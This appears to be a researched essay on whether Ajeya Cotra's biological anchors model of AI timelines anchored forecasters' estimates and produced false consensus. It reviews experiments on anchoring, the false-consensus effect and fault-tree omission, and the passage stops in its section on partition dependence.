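# Does a shared AI timeline model anchor opinion and create false consensus?

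## How a shared timeline model works and how it could shape opinion

An AI timeline is a person's probability distribution over the year in which AI reaches some stated level, which people often summarize as a median year. In the early 2020s, many of the timelines circulating among people who work on AI risk drew on a single 2020 document by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from AI. Her method, usually called "biological anchors", uses quantities from biology, such as the computing power of a human brain, to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), then projects when someone could afford that much. TAI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra set the threshold at economic growth ten times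 faster than today's, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years rather than every twenty-five.

Cotra circulated her report as a draft. Her September 2020 post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the estimates were still in flux and that she had not pinned down many of the inputs. In the report itself, she asked people not to share its key graphs on social media. The estimates spread anyway. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, summarized the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI* and called it the forecast he found most informative. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he called its method "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 visual guide from the research institute Epoch AI, judged it likely that the report had strongly influenced many AI safety researchers,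 and just as likely that few of them had read it in full.

A shared timeline model may pull people's estimates towards its own numbers and lead them to neglect considerations it doesn't include. If ten people who have all read it say "around 2050", they might not be giving ten independent opinions. These effects could matter for funding as well as belief. Cotra told Filan that the deciding question for her foundation was whether TAI had a probability in the tens of percent of arriving within ten to twenty years. If she had found no plausible way for it to arrive within thirty years, she would have expected the foundation to care more about slow investments, such as work with high school students.

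### The biological anchors model

The first half of the timeline model estimates how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer) it would take to train a transformative AI model with 2020 methods. The second half projects when a developer could pay for that much computation.

The estimate of required computation starts from the brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, estimated that the brain performs the equivalent of very roughly 10^15 FLOP per second, reasoning that it has up to 10^15 synapses, each of which fires about once a second and performs about one operation each time. Cotra multiplied this by ten because human designs tend to do worse than evolved ones (she compares cameras with eyes). She therefore assumed that a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much as a person does in one second.

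Running such a model is cheap next to training it. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, computes the training cost as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the FLOP per subjective second. P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network, with a central estimate of about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the network; Cotra takes α to be about 0.8. H is the effective horizon length: roughly, how much experience it takes to find out whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that could be a second. For running a company it could be years. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty, and since it multiplies everything else, a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times more computation. (METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses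 "time horizon" for something else, the length of task that a model can complete.)

Three of the biological anchors use this formula with short, medium and long horizons. A fourth keeps the formula but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome. The last two instead count computation directly, one over a human childhood and the other over the whole evolution of animals with neurons. The table gives Cotra's weights and the median requirements as Epoch AI reports them.

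| Biological anchor | What it assumes | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
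| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals with neurons performed | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these suffices | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra's text has six anchors with the weights above, but retellings differ on the details. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective blog post that calls the report the landmark forecast of its period, lists five anchors. Epoch AI's guide roughly swaps the weights of the short and long horizons (15% and 20%).

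She combined these distributions into one after removing everything below about 10^23 FLOP, the computation used for AlphaStar, a StarCraft-playing system. She reasoned that if so little computation were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model. The combined distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude, as she told Filan. For the last row of the table she assumed no TAI this century, so her forecast cannot exceed 90% by 2100, whatever happens to prices.

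On the affordability side there are three trends:

- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years, starting from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, and levels off after a millionfold improvement.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's GDP.
- Better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, with a limit that varies by biological anchor.

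Multiply what money can buy by the gain from algorithms and the product is effective compute. A stripped-down version of the model then fits on one line:

years until TAI = log(required effective compute / available effective compute) / log(yearly growth factor)

GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. If TAI needs 10^35, a little above the medium-horizon median, the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. Astral Codex Ten puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6x a year. That is 0.556 orders of magnitude a year (the base-10 logarithm of 3.6), so the gap would take about 21.6 years to close, which puts TAI in the early 2040s. This result is sensitive to the growth rate. With a 2.5-year halving time for algorithms, the three trends listed above multiply to just under 2.5x a year, and the gap would take about 31 years to close. Later measurements put the true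 growth well above both rates. The full model uses the whole mixture of biological anchors instead of a single gap, and it lets growth slow as spending and hardware reach their limits.

Cotra's 2020 model gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra rounded the median to 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that this was also close to her overall view at the time, including considerations outside the model. She also published conservative and aggressive versions. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of TAI by 2036 as 2% in the conservative version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one, with a conservative median of 2090. Anyone who remembers only "2050" misses both the spread of probabilities around that date and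 the differences between the versions.

### Three suspected effects

The simplest worry is that seeing a model's estimate shifts a forecaster's own estimate towards it. Suppose a forecaster working alone would have said 2075, but after reading that a careful model gives 2052, she says 2062. Psychologists would call 2052 a numerical anchor, meaning a number that draws a later judgement towards it. (The term is unrelated to "biological anchors".) But part of her shift may be reasonable, since the model contains evidence she lacked. The shift is a bias only to the extent that it goes beyond what that evidence warrants.

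Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to err on the late side than the early side, yet he wrote that his best guesses about dates were similar to the report's. His stated reason was that he preferred to err on the conservative side. His guesses could equally reflect a pull toward the report's numbers or an openly explained judgement call, and it is hard to tell which from the outside.

Anchoring could also affect the inputs people choose. Cotra supplied a spreadsheet in which her values are the defaults, and users can replace them. In 2022, the blogger at Astral Codex Ten redistributed the weights, cut the ceiling on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2%, sped up algorithmic progress and slowed down hardware progress. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065, which he found surprisingly little. Some of his changes offset each other, which helps explain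 the small shift. But he started from Cotra's values and left some unchanged, and nobody knows what he would have entered if the cells had been blank.

A second suspicion is that the model leads people to neglect what it leaves out. It treats computation as the bottleneck. A forecaster who would otherwise worry about a war that cuts off the supply of chips, or a law against very large training runs, will find no row for either in the spreadsheet. He might spend his time on whether hardware prices halve every 2.5 or every 3.5 years and leave both risks out of his estimate. Cotra was open about the model's omissions. She told Filan that a shortage of data and training environments could delay TAI even after the computation became affordable, and that many specialised systems could together bring it about sooner than one giant model. She also thought that the uncertainty outside the model was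 considerable but smaller than the uncertainty inside it. A reader who accepts that last judgement without much thought may feel free to ignore the missing factors. Whether readers actually do this is an empirical question, and a written caveat may or may not make up for a missing row.

A shared model can also make one source look like several independent ones. In 2022, Astral Codex Ten reported that the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052 for a similar question, the same year as Cotra's, and added that its forecasters could have read her report. The same post cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 352 AI experts, whose median for AI that outperforms humans at all tasks was 2062. Although that is ten years later than Cotra's figure, the survey is better corroboration than the Metaculus forecast in this respect, because the experts answered before her report existed and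 could not have been influenced by it. When people rely on the same source, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately, and a list of names and dates does not show whether they did.

Four of the model's six biological anchors give dates within twenty years of 2050, and Astral Codex Ten discussed whether this agreement was reassuring or suspicious. The six estimates are not independent, though, because they all use the same projections of price and spending, and all except evolution use the same estimate of the brain's computing power.

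How a person came to agree also matters. With the phrase "non-trust-based", Karnofsky was in effect claiming to have weighed the argument himself. A person can instead defer, adopting a forecast because of who made it without judging the argument. If Epoch AI was right that few people read the whole report, some of its influence must have come through deference or summaries. A person who defers adds very little to the evidence, however sincerely she holds the view.

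### The false-consensus effect is a different error

In psychology, the false-consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own view, which is different from agreement that comes from a shared source. Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, in *False Consensus Effect*, describe the experiment that established it, the first study in a 1977 paper by Ross, Greene and House. Each participant read one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two courses of action, estimated what percentage of their peers would take each, and then said which they would take themselves. For all four stories, people who chose an option gave higher estimates of how common it was than people who rejected it. A 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests from 23 studies found the effect highly significant and moderate in size.

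In that experiment people misjudge how many others hold a view. When agreement comes from a shared source, someone can count correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion. A researcher who knows that exactly eight of her ten colleagues say 2050 has not made the false-consensus error. But if all eight took the date from Cotra, she is wrong to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

The two can compound. Suppose 30 of 100 people at a workshop hold medians near 2050, and 25 of them got theirs from the report while five worked theirs out separately. One of the 30 guesses that 60 people share her view. She now believes there are 60 independent judgements, when there are only 30 people and about six lines of reasoning (the report's and the other five). This combination is plausible under one of the standard explanations of the false-consensus effect, which is that people spend their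 time with others like themselves and so meet a skewed sample of views. A group that reads the same reports is such a sample. Zubrod and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Luzsa and Mayr in which news feeds full of agreeing posts led people to overestimate public support for their own opinions. Participants with a strong interest in the topic were more sceptical of such cues, and AI forecasters presumably have a strong interest in AI. None of these studies was about timelines, so how far the effect applies to this debate is a guess.

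### Three things that can narrow

When people say a famous model "narrowed the debate", they may mean that it reduced any of three things: the spread between forecasters, which is how far apart their median years are; the width of a forecast, which is how many years one person's distribution covers; or the range of reasons, which is the set of factors and arguments that people in the debate treat as relevant. A model can narrow one of these while widening another.

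Cotra told Filan that before her report, people talked about timelines in an artificially bimodal way. One cluster thought that a computer as powerful as a brain was already cheap and that AI could arrive any day. Another thought that deep learning would never produce AI and put its arrival about seventy years away. She believed that people's distributions should be more spread out, given how little anyone knew, and she saw the report as justifying a single broad hump.

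In an invented example, one person in 2019 places nearly all her probability between 2022 and 2032, with a median of 2027. Another places nearly all of his between 2075 and 2105, with a median of 2090. Both then read the report and adopt its distribution, which puts about 10% of the probability before 2031, 70% between 2031 and 2100, and 20% after 2100. The gap between their medians falls from 63 years to zero, which looks like a consensus forming, but each person is now far less certain than before. Researchers could therefore report that opinion narrowed or broadened, depending on whether they compared medians or looked at individual distributions.

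The range of reasons can also grow or shrink. Earlier forecasts from biology mostly estimated when a computer as powerful as a brain would become cheap. Cotra added the cost of finding the right program to run on it, so both of our readers have gained a consideration. The second reader may also have lost one, because his belief that deep learning would stall has shrunk to a 10% remainder that he no longer examines. Critics could just as easily increase the spread of dates by publishing wildly different ones, while all arguing about the same four inputs.

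### The case for a common model

Despite these risks, a shared model is useful because it helps people who disagree about dates find out why. Suppose one person says 2034 and another says 2047. Without a model, each can only restate the number or appeal to experience. With the one-line formula, they can convert their dates into compute requirements. At growth of 3.6x a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP, 2034 corresponds to a requirement of 10^31 FLOP and 2047 to 10^38. Those are roughly the ends of the range that Cotra gives for brain-sized networks, and the difference between them comes from the effective horizon length. The two people can then argue about whether an AI system can learn long projects from short pieces of practice, a question they can test against evidence.

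When a forecast states its quantities, others can also check them and show publicly which are wrong. Because Cotra wrote down her growth rates, later writers could compare them with the record and say which one had failed and by how much. They couldn't have done this with a bare estimate of "around 2050". Disagreement over inputs is also easier to see than disagreement over hunches, so a common model could in principle show how much of a group's agreement on the date hides disagreement about the inputs.

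These benefits apply only to disagreements about the quantities in the model. Someone who doubts that computation is the right thing to measure has no input to dispute, and must either argue from outside the model or express the doubt as a number that represents it poorly. Tools for comparing inputs could also influence people's estimates. When *Draft report on AI timelines* came out, the non-profit research lab Ought connected its forecasting platform Elicit to the model so that readers could see other people's forecasts for various parameters (Cotra, 2020). This is a quick way to find out where people differ, provided that they write down their own values before they look.

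## Experiments on numbers that pull later estimates

Psychologists have studied numerical anchors for about fifty years, often using numbers that carry no information about the question. In the best-known experiment, from 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. The wheel looked random, but they had rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65 (Collins, 2025, *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*). They asked each participant whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accurate answers did not reduce the difference.

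### How strong the pull is

In 1995, Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed a way to measure anchoring that works for any quantity. They first had a calibration group estimate the quantity without an anchor. They then took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates and used them as the low and high anchors for other people. The anchoring index is

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

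An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36.

Suppose one group of forecasters considers whether TAI will arrive before or after 2040, and a similar group considers the same question about 2060. With an index of 0.4, their medians would be 0.4 × 20 = 8 years apart, although both groups had the same evidence. The index alone would not show which group had moved. If the medians were 2046 and 2054, and a calibration group's median was also 2054, then only the 2040 date had an effect.

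In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, published in *Management Science*, Schley and Weingarten pooled 2,601 effect sizes from research on anchoring, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. The average effect was g = 0.825, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If forecasters' median years had a standard deviation of 15 years, an effect this size would put the two groups about 12 years apart. The average effect stayed large after they corrected for extensive publication bias.

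Results varied widely around that average, and about 94% of the variance came from real differences among the studies rather than from chance in sampling. Effects were weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when it measured something other than the quantity in question, or when people saw it incidentally and did not compare it with anything. A much larger replication of a 2008 experiment on incidental anchors found no effect, according to a commenter on the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*.

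Economists have also had trouble reproducing the effects of random anchors. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a study in which Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis tried to reproduce a well-known result that a random number changed what people would pay for ordinary goods. They found very weak anchoring for the goods and none for lotteries. Maniadis's *Anchoring in economics* describes a meta-analysis of 53 studies of buying and selling prices, which found a moderate overall effect, smaller than early studies had reported. Anchors that were not random had stronger effects. The date from a published timeline model is not random, it is in the same units as the answer, and readers consider it deliberately. Each of these differences should make it influence estimates more than a number spun on a wheel does.

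Anchoring could also affect the width of a forecast. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when people state a range, they start from their best guess and move too little in each direction. In most of the studies they reviewed, about 30% of the true values fell outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. A forecaster who builds a range around "2052" could be overconfident for the same reason, but one who adopts Cotra's whole distribution would not, because it is already very wide. Question format matters too. In a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers, question framing was the only significant predictor of timelines once the analysis included features of the survey, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

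### Why a number pulls

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. A person starts at the anchor, moves away from it in steps, and stops at the first value that seems plausible. Suppose a forecaster finds every date between 2045 and 2080 plausible. If she starts from 2030, she will stop near 2045, and if she starts from 2100, she will stop near 2080.

Under the insufficient adjustment model, people in a hurry should stop adjusting sooner and end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies (hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance) with 898 participants in total.

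| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Pull towards the anchor | Stronger with less time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type the lengths of rivers | 180 | 2 minutes in total, or no limit | Large | No |
| Click on a scale to show distances between cities | 290 | 4 to 22 seconds each | Reversed | No |
| Choose between two counts of letters | 60 | 1 second each, or no limit | None detected | No |
| Type answers to general-knowledge questions | 368 | 7 seconds each, or no limit | Large | No |

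In the river study, each question came with a hint that the true length was below or above a figure that was either twice or half the real length. Estimates after high hints averaged 1,567 km more than estimates after low hints. The gap was 1,629 km for people under time pressure and 1,507 km for the rest, a difference that chance could easily produce. In the city study, raising the anchor by 100 km lowered the estimates by about 56 km. Röseler and colleagues concluded that psychologists should discard the current version of the adjustment model, although they hope for a version in which people move back and forth.

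The failures in the middle two rows of the table also matter for timelines because they show how much anchoring depends on how people answer. A forecaster who writes down a year uses the format in which anchoring was large. A forecaster who draws a probability curve on a chart might be less affected, but no participant in these studies drew one.

Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering whether TAI will arrive after 2060 brings to mind facts that fit a late date, such as past disappointments in AI research, and people then base their estimates on those facts. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, looked for a pattern that earlier researchers had treated as evidence of this process. They did not find it in four experiments, and a fifth experiment with a different method failed as well. Bahník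 and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, found some support for the theory. They reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it only brings to mind information that the question would have brought to mind anyway, and they observed this in some conditions.

An anchor might instead change how people use the scale without changing their beliefs. After thinking about 2100, a forecaster may feel that 2060 is soon, and write "2060" where she would otherwise have written "2045". If this were the cause, each new number on the scale should erase the effect of the one before. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had participants compare each of thirteen objects with a different random number on the same scale before they made any estimates. Each estimate still moved towards the number that had been paired with that object.

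*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* is the largest recent experiment on these questions, a preregistered study with 1,968 participants. It found that distracting people with a second mental task strengthened anchoring, as did more extreme anchors. The overall pattern best fitted adjustment, along with accounts in which anchors matter more when a person's own estimate is noisy. This is hard to reconcile with the four null results on time pressure. Psychologists have much stronger evidence that anchoring happens than for why it happens, so theory offers little help in predicting how long a model's date would keep influencing a reader, or what would stop it.

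### Whether expertise protects people

Anchors can affect professionals. Röseler and colleagues cite experiments in which irrelevant numbers shifted judges' decisions and experts' estimates of house prices. But knowledge seems to weaken the effect. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a question were less affected, and *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's paper, also lists knowledge among the factors associated with weaker effects.

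Neither finding shows that knowledge itself reduces anchoring, since knowledgeable people may differ in other ways. Mayer addressed this problem in *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully*, a 2025 conference presentation, by training some participants but not others before a perceptual estimation task. In two preregistered experiments with 567 participants, those who received training showed less anchoring. Extreme anchors had more influence than moderate ones, but the results were inconclusive on whether relevant anchors have more influence than irrelevant ones.

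Much of this may not carry over to AI timelines. Forecasters can't practise on past arrivals of TAI the way people can practise a perceptual task until their estimates are good. They may know a great deal about neural networks and still have a very unstable sense of whether 2045 or 2065 is the better guess. It would also be hard to identify forecasters who resist anchors. Röseler, Weber and colleagues analysed more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and found that most tasks measure an individual's susceptibility very poorly.

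Anchoring may have affected one expert forecast about AI. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public from October 2025 to February 2026. Some economic models give growth of 30% a year or more if AI becomes fully autonomous, but the economists predicted far less, even for a scenario of rapid progress. According to InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*, the researchers suggested that participants may have relied too heavily on the historical data displayed prominently beside the questions. They also suggested that the scenario was less extreme than the one in those models. Comparing these forecasts with those of economists who answered without the historical data would help to decide between these explanations.

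### People who adjust a model's forecast

The wheel is a poor comparison for a timeline model, which comes with an argument and at least some claim to accuracy. A closer one is an experiment in which a person decides whether to keep a statistical model's prediction. Rastogi and colleagues ran two such experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), and Collins has gone through both in detail.

Online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a class. They saw information about each student and the prediction of a simple statistical model that used the ten most informative facts. In a training round of 15 students, the workers learned the right answer after each guess. Rastogi and colleagues told them that the model was 85% accurate and chose training cases to match that figure. Its real accuracy on the test data was 66.5%. For the main round of 36 students, the researchers reversed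 eight of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%.

Rastogi and colleagues then varied the time workers had for each prediction between 10 and 25 seconds. With more time, the workers rejected the reversed predictions more often, which the researchers took as a sign that people were adjusting away from an anchor. Collins is unconvinced because, by his reading, the result barely reaches statistical significance and the analysis was not preregistered. He also suggests that workers may follow the model by default and overrule it only when they see a clear reason to, rather than adjusting from an anchor.

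The second experiment is closer to the case of AI timelines, because the workers had relevant facts that the model lacked. Rastogi and colleagues removed the students' study hours, social hours and extra educational support from the model but still showed them to the workers. A forecaster who knows about export controls on chips is in a similar position when she reads a model that has no input for them. One group worked without the model, and four groups saw its predictions under different time limits. The group without the model did better than all the others when the model was wrong, but much worse when it was right. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group, since the weakened model was roughly as accurate as an unaided person. Even with the extra facts, people who saw the model's predictions were no more accurate than the model alone.

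In many other tasks, the model is better than the person, and people usually err by moving too far from it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose whether to rely on a model's forecasts. Some could not change the forecasts, while others could make limited changes or use the forecasts however they liked. People were more willing to rely on the model if they could modify its forecasts, and this improved their accuracy, mostly because more of them used the model. Collins reanalysed the data for the people who chose the model. When the size of each adjustment was limited, their changes made no difference to accuracy on average. When the number of forecasts they could change was limited, their changes made the forecasts worse. He concludes that people usually anchor too weakly on such models.

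Researchers can fit a model of exam results to thousands of students and check it against thousands more. They cannot check Cotra's model this way because there have been no previous transitions to TAI, so the finding that people should trust models more does not apply to hers without a separate reason to trust it.

### When moving towards the model is correct

Collins's main objection to Rastogi and colleagues is that the workers had good reason to follow the model. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, and their experience in training had confirmed it. Following good information is not a bias just because it sometimes leads to a mistake. The same objection applies to a timeline model.

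The forecaster from the earlier example, who moved from 2075 to 2062 after reading a model that gave 2052, covered 13 of the 23 years between her own date and the model's, so she gave the model a weight of about 0.57. Suppose her own errors and the model's are independent and neither runs systematically early or late. Then the most accurate average gives the model the weight

w = s² / (s² + m²)

where s is the standard deviation of her errors and m is that of the model's, both in years. Let s be 20. If m is also 20, the model deserves half the weight and she should say about 2063 or 2064, very near her actual answer. If m is 15, she should say 2060 and has moved too little. If m is 30, she should say 2068 and has moved six years too far. Her behaviour is the same in each case, and only the reliability of the model decides whether it counts as anchoring.

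For a real timeline, both m and s are unknown. The width of the model's distribution gives some indication of m, and Cotra's is wide enough to suggest that m is large. A reader who has heard only the median is likely to think the model is more precise than its author did, and so give it too much weight. The formula also fails if the forecaster had already used some of the same evidence, such as the trend in hardware prices, because her errors would then be correlated with the model's.

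To separate anchoring from justified updating, a study has to measure what people would estimate without the model, how far they move after seeing it, and how far its evidence warrants moving. With exam results, researchers can use the outcomes to work out how much movement was warranted. With TAI, they would need to keep the evidence the same and vary only the number people see first. They could give every participant both the conservative and aggressive versions of Cotra's spreadsheet, with the same explanation, and randomly choose which version each participant sees first. Any consistent difference between the two groups' final timelines would be anchoring, because everyone had the same information.

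Participants in such a study would have to know that the version they saw was chosen by a coin flip. Otherwise they could reasonably assume that experts preferred it. But anchors that people know to be random tend to have weaker effects, so the study would probably understate the effect of a default that an author had chosen carefully. This difficulty exists throughout the research on anchoring, because the numbers that look informative have the largest effects and are also the ones people have most reason to use.

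### An experiment that randomised AI timelines

At least one experiment has randomly assigned AI timelines to people. Menon and Zhang divided 2,440 US adults into a control group and three groups that read about job losses from "transformative AI" arriving in 2026, 2030 or 2060, according to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates the survey to March 2024. Reading any of the timelines made people somewhat more concerned about unemployment from technology. Earlier dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation, or money for retraining.

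UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that shorter timelines did not meaningfully change people's own predictions of when job losses would occur. The assigned dates were up to 34 years apart, so an anchoring index near the wheel's 0.36 would have produced a gap of about 12 years in those predictions.

This is evidence against the idea that any date for transformative AI will pull a reader's own estimate toward it, but it is weak evidence about forecasters. The participants were ordinary adults who read a short message, and they were asked when jobs would disappear, which they may have thought depended on employers and governments as much as on AI. Reading a short message is also very different from spending a weekend changing the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet. No known experiment has randomly assigned forecasters to see the biological anchors model, or any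 other detailed timeline model, and compared their timelines with those of people who had not seen it.

### Countermeasures

Some attempts to weaken anchoring have worked. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects in studies that included a debiasing intervention, and the metastudy confirmed this experimentally. One well-known technique is to consider the opposite. For a timeline, people would list reasons why the model's date could be wrong before choosing their own. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that this counteracts anchoring. They explained it with selective accessibility, the theory that later failed several tests, but the exercise could still help for another reason.

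Lighter measures have worked less well. Putting a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect in the metastudy. In a 2022 replication, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues found that warning people about anchoring did not reduce it. The evidence on rewards for accuracy is mixed. Among the studies Schley and Weingarten collected, anchoring effects were smaller in those with incentives. But incentives made little or no difference in the metastudy, and Maniadis and his co-authors detected no effect of incentives in the pricing studies. Rewarding accuracy may therefore protect forecasting platforms from anchoring less than their operators would hope.

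An obvious precaution is for forecasters to record their own estimates before seeing the model, which also makes it possible to measure how far each person moved. None of the experiments described here tested whether this reduces anchoring. It could also lead forecasters to give the model too little weight. Röseler and colleagues note that in experiments on advice, people typically underweight other people's information compared with their own, and a forecaster who has just written down 2075 may defend it against a model that ought to change her mind.

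Anything that makes people resist a model in general risks making them reject its correct predictions too. In their second experiment, Rastogi and colleagues tried several ways of allotting time, including giving people extra time on cases where the model had low confidence. Collins noticed that whenever the workers followed fewer of the model's wrong predictions, they also followed fewer of its right ones, so their overall accuracy stayed about the same.

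## Experiments on factors left off a list

A forecaster who resists a timeline model's dates may still overlook factors the model leaves out. The best-known evidence that people do this comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), a study that used the example of a car that won't start. Fault trees are diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into categories. Engineers rely on them when a hazard is too new to have a record of accidents, so they have to decide for themselves which causes to include.

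### The car that would not start

The same three psychologists described the experiment again in a later review, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They asked students to imagine 100 trips delayed because a car failed to start, and to estimate how many of the delays came from each category on a tree diagram. One group saw six named categories and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw pruned trees, with three of the named categories removed. The researchers told every group that the last category was there because the named ones probably didn't cover everything.

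| Category | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree A (29 people) | Pruned tree B (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Consistent share for "all other problems" | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

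The last row adds the full-tree shares of the removed categories to the 7.8% for "all other problems". On tree A, 39 percentage points should have moved into "all other problems", but it gained only about 6. On tree B, it gained about 15 of the 53 points that should have moved.

The students who saw tree A answered almost as if the missing faults never happened. If starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist, the full-tree shares of the other four categories would scale up to about 43%, 32%, 12% and 13%. The students gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%. The match was less close for tree B.

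The researchers had no statistics on real breakdowns, so they compared the students' answers with those of other students. The experiment therefore shows that the groups were inconsistent with each other, but not which was closer to the truth.

Slovic and colleagues also tested professional mechanics averaging about 15 years of experience. The 13 mechanics who saw the full tree gave "all other problems" 6.0%. The 16 who saw tree A gave it 21.5%, when 44.1% would have been consistent. The researchers judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved only 16%. The size of that advantage is very uncertain, however, because the study included so few mechanics.

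A second study replicated the students' result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. Unlike the shares in the table, this estimate did not have to add up to 100% with others, which makes it more like an AI timeline.

Fischhoff and colleagues also varied other features of the tree. Adding detail had only small effects, but a category seemed more important when they split it into two branches. A factor in a timeline model might likewise get more attention in its own row than in a note under another. Caveats may not make up for what a model omits. Cotra wrote openly about her model's omissions, but the students had also read that their list was incomplete, and their judgments were still inconsistent.

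### Why people underestimate what is missing

One possible reason is availability. People judge how likely a cause is by how easily it comes to mind, and an unlisted cause may not come to mind at all. A student looking at tree A, for example, may not think of a broken starter motor.

A student could also reasonably assume that a diagram drawn by an expert includes the major faults, so whatever falls under "all other problems" must be rare. That would make the result much less worrying. Alternatively, the categories may be ambiguous. A corroded cable between the battery and the starter could belong to either category, so a student whose diagram has no row for the starting system might reasonably count it under "battery".

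Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They varied the cover story's credibility, measured availability by having people come up with causes, and measured ambiguity by having people sort causes into categories. They found that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that ambiguity added to the problem when a tree's designers could not remove it. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the underestimation.

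I would be cautious about applying that last finding to biological anchors.

 

Readers of a timeline model know who wrote it and how much work went into it, so they can infer something from which factors the author included. A forecaster who gives little weight to a factor because Cotra left it out may be reasoning well, provided she did so because the factor was minor and not because it was hard to model.

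### Equal shares for whatever is on the list

The categories on a list can also affect estimates when the list is complete. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal split over the categories they are given. The probabilities therefore change when the same possibilities are divided differently, an effect called partition dependence. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start from equal probabilities and then adjust too little for what they know. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

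Their explanation resembles the insufficient adjustment model of anchoring, which did badly in the experiments on time pressure. The lean towards equal shares could be real even if people don't arrive at it by adjusting in steps. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model that describes the result without depending on the steps. For a list of n categories, it amounts to

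judged probability = λ × (1/n) + (1 − λ) × underlying belief

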